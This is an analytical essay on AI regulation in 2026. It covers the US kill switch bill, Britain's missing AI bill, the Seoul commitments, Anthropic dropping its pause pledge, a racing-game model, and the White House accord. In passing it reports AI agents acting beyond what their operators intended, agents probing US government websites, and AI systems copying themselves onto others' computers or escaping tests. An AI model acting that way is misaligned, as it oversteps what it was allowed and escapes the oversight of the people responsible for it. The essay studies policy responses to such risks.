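Lieu later returned to the subject more forcefully. In a November 2025 talk, he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REP LIEU TEDX TALK*, 2025). On 23 July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). *AI is already too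 powerful* (Lieu, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as its main argument. The attack gave him the example of concrete harm he had asked for, though his talk shows that he was already impatient before it.

In September, Lieu asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to call members back to Washington to pass safeguards. Johnson refused and warned of losing the race to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

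Lieu acted on his concern with a bill that requires fairly little of the industry and would cost companies much less than a pause. He said in Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* that the bill would not slow down how companies build their models. It would also be of limited use against a system that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won Britain's election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the aim in vaguer words that month, when it announced its planned laws, but it did not publish a bill. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation to align with the Trump administration.

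Official concern kept growing. On 7 September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that AI agents had repeatedly acted beyond what their operators intended, including in an incident at the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The following week, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

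In November, a committee of MPs from three parties reported that, without a law, the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The institute has no guaranteed access to new models before release, and nobody has to tell it about incidents. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator with the power to pause risky training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

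On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He cited the institute's belief, of which it was not certain, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). His main response was to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

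Burnham did not make the 2024 promise, since Keir Starmer led the party then. An international agreement may also achieve more than a British law, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. But Britain could pursue both, and a government with its own law would find it easier to ask others for one. More than two years after the election, British ministers have become much more worried about AI but have still not introduced the bill.

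### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it the level at which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

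Outsiders can easily check the first promise. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. Twenty had signed the commitments by then, so eight had apparently missed the deadline.

The promise not to build a dangerous model is far harder to check, because each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable and whether its model has reached it. The British committee heard in 2026 that companies still apply different thresholds and judge their own systems against them. If no company has ever stopped under this promise, outsiders cannot tell whether the models were all safe enough or the thresholds were set too high.

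Even simpler matters have led to disputes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google answered that it was keeping its promises, and the dispute ended there because no one had the authority to settle it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic went further than most in September 2023, when it pledged to pause training more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy containing that pledge with one that omitted it. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

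Four weeks before Anthropic loosened one of the few restraints that anybody had accepted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pressure against restraint in an essay. He wrote that AI would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and that such a "glittering prize" makes it very difficult for civilisation to restrain AI at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls this his bleakest passage.

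Anthropic may have honestly changed its mind. Stopping alone could leave the world less safe, as many people argue about China. Anthropic's 2024 policy already allowed for lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, so the pledge had never been absolute. By 2026, there was still no federal law to restrain its rivals.

However, the new evidence was about what a lone pause would achieve, not about how dangerous AI is, and Anthropic had not become less worried. A promise to stop is mostly useful when stopping is expensive, and other companies or governments that had relied on this one learned that Anthropic would not keep it under strong competition. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for companies that were behind.

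### Why each company would rather race

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)). If they stop, less conscientious people replace them, but if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm.

A small table can show how this trap works with only two companies, each of which can slow down or race. The scores are invented and combine profit and safety. Company A's score comes first in each cell.

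| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or doubts the danger.

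Suppose a regulator fines any company that races, lowering its payoff by *F* points. Racing against a slow rival is then worth 5 − *F*, which is less than the 3 points from slowing down if *F* is above 2. Racing against a racing rival is worth 1 − *F*, which is less than the 0 points from slowing down if *F* is above 1. With any fine above 2, each company therefore does better by slowing down, whatever the other does.

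A fine that is too small can hurt the more careful company. With a fine of 1.5 points, a company still does better by racing if its rival slows down (3.5 points against 3), but not if its rival races (−0.5 against 0). One company will probably race and pay the fine while the other slows down and gets nothing. If the regulator catches only a quarter of offenders, the fine has to exceed 8 points to have the same effect as a fine above 2 points that every offender pays.

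### Getting out without a law

Companies can sometimes escape the trap by themselves, because they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each slows down until the other races, and from then on always races. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round after each one, slowing down pays when:

3 ÷ (1 − *p*) > 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above one half. The left side is what a company can expect from slowing down for as long as the game lasts, and the right side is what it gets from racing once and then being stuck in a race.

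Verification helps because it shortens the time a company can cheat before its rival notices. If the rival takes two rounds to notice instead of one, *p* has to be above 71%. This is the best argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, even if they have no power to stop anything.

Repeated interaction is a poor way to sustain voluntary restraint if one round might be the last. A company that expects to leave every rival behind by building a self-improving AI has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards, so restraint may fail when it matters most.

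Reputation can also change the scores. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become interested in that practice too. If such benefits were worth more than 2 points, they would work as well as a fine. Amodei admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in.

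The table may also exaggerate the problem. If executives fear a catastrophe enough, racing against a slow rival might be worth only 2 to them. Each company would then slow down if it were sure the other would, so they would need proof of each other's conduct but no penalty. It is hard to tell from what AI companies' leaders say whether they are in this position or the harsher one in the table, since executives in either position would have reason to support a joint slowdown in public.

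### The slowdowns of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, some companies slowed down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August. In mid-September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described that run as reportedly on hold, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has paused. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

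On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of AI agents could do. He had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, on the grounds that the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world. If that was his real reason, he changed his mind in response to new evidence, as one would hope.

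Amodei's plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. The second part may need a legal exemption, because competition rules can forbid rivals from agreeing to such limits. Amodei asked the US government to consider waivers.

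Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, who have since started work. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and make the model more reliable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models, and now waits 14 days before using each new leading model to help build the next one.

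Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But in September he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

Google seems to have done the opposite, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This looks like what the racing company in the table does, though Hassabis had never promised to delay anything. The six-week delay was also in training stronger models, which is different from releasing models.

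In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to make restraint compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, including government authority to block unsafe models and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics found it too weak and wanted a ban on superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thought it went too far, objecting that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators in check and that established companies would end up writing rules to keep others out.

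Le Pogam's second point deserves an answer, because a penalty that stops companies from racing also protects the company in the lead. But a company asking for a law that would also bind itself is probably more serious about slowing down than one that only agrees with an essay.

### An accord with no penalty

The US government chose a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

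- controls on its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee all of this

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps" one day.

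The administration says openly that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump argued that the companies would not let anything go wrong because their own survival was at stake, and that they would be "policing each other" (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*).

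This argument has some merit, since a company whose model hacks its customers will lose them. But a company can't lose more than it has, so an accident that bankrupts it and one that kills millions of people cost its shareholders about the same. The argument therefore works for ordinary failures but weakens as the possible harm grows. The trap in the table also remains, since each company could want a safe industry and still hope that others would do most of the slowing down.

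On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul promise not to build dangerous models, but a company that misses them risks only embarrassment.

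### Rules that do bind

Some binding rules already exist, and others are on their way.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | Postponed | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |

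The EU has the strongest of these powers. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies must also report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident. If the term covers only harm that has already happened, a company might not have to report an AI that escapes from a test and hurts nobody.

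New York's law will require safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are trivial for a company the size of Anthropic, and probably far below 2 points in the terms of the table. They punish failures to plan and report, and no rule in this list makes it illegal to develop AI quickly.

California's law shows how limited rules can be. It requires large AI companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, but lets them change the policy if they publish the change and their reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not stop the company.

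Legislation can also be blocked, delayed or replaced before it takes effect. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, after members of Congress had pushed back against it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024)). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its first set of duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, shortly before they were due to start. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect.

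A new federal law may also need enough votes in Congress to override a veto by Trump. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats then won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, who wants strong AI laws, thinks narrower measures such as kill switches and mandatory incident reports have a better chance.

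Governments can also use laws written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules to issue an order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu cites this as proof that Washington had to improvise. It is also the clearest case here of a government stopping a model, and it didn't require a new law or a company's promise.

### What a handful of cases can't prove

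These cases fit the view that people who accept that the risk is real need a binding rule before they will make large sacrifices to address it. They don't prove it, partly because they are not a random sample. Broken pledges get more attention than kept ones. Someone who collected only kept promises, such as the arrival of Anthropic's evaluators, could make voluntary action look much better.

The cases are not independent either. Most of them involve Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which faced the same competition under the same US president. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had passed its bill in 2024, or if Anthropic had kept its pledge and perhaps lost its influence as a result.

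The contrast between voluntary and binding measures is also not clear-cut. Companies may have signed the White House accord partly to avoid a law, in which case the threat of a law partly explains whatever they do voluntarily. Legislators also find it easier to pass rules that companies already accept, so good compliance with such a rule might show only that it required little.

A more informative study would compare promises that the same companies made at the same time. A researcher could list every promise the companies signed in Seoul and score whether each company kept it, before and after the EU's duties began in August 2025. If the companies improved more on the promises that had become legal duties in Europe than on the rest, the law would be a likely reason, unless the EU had picked the promises that were easiest to keep.
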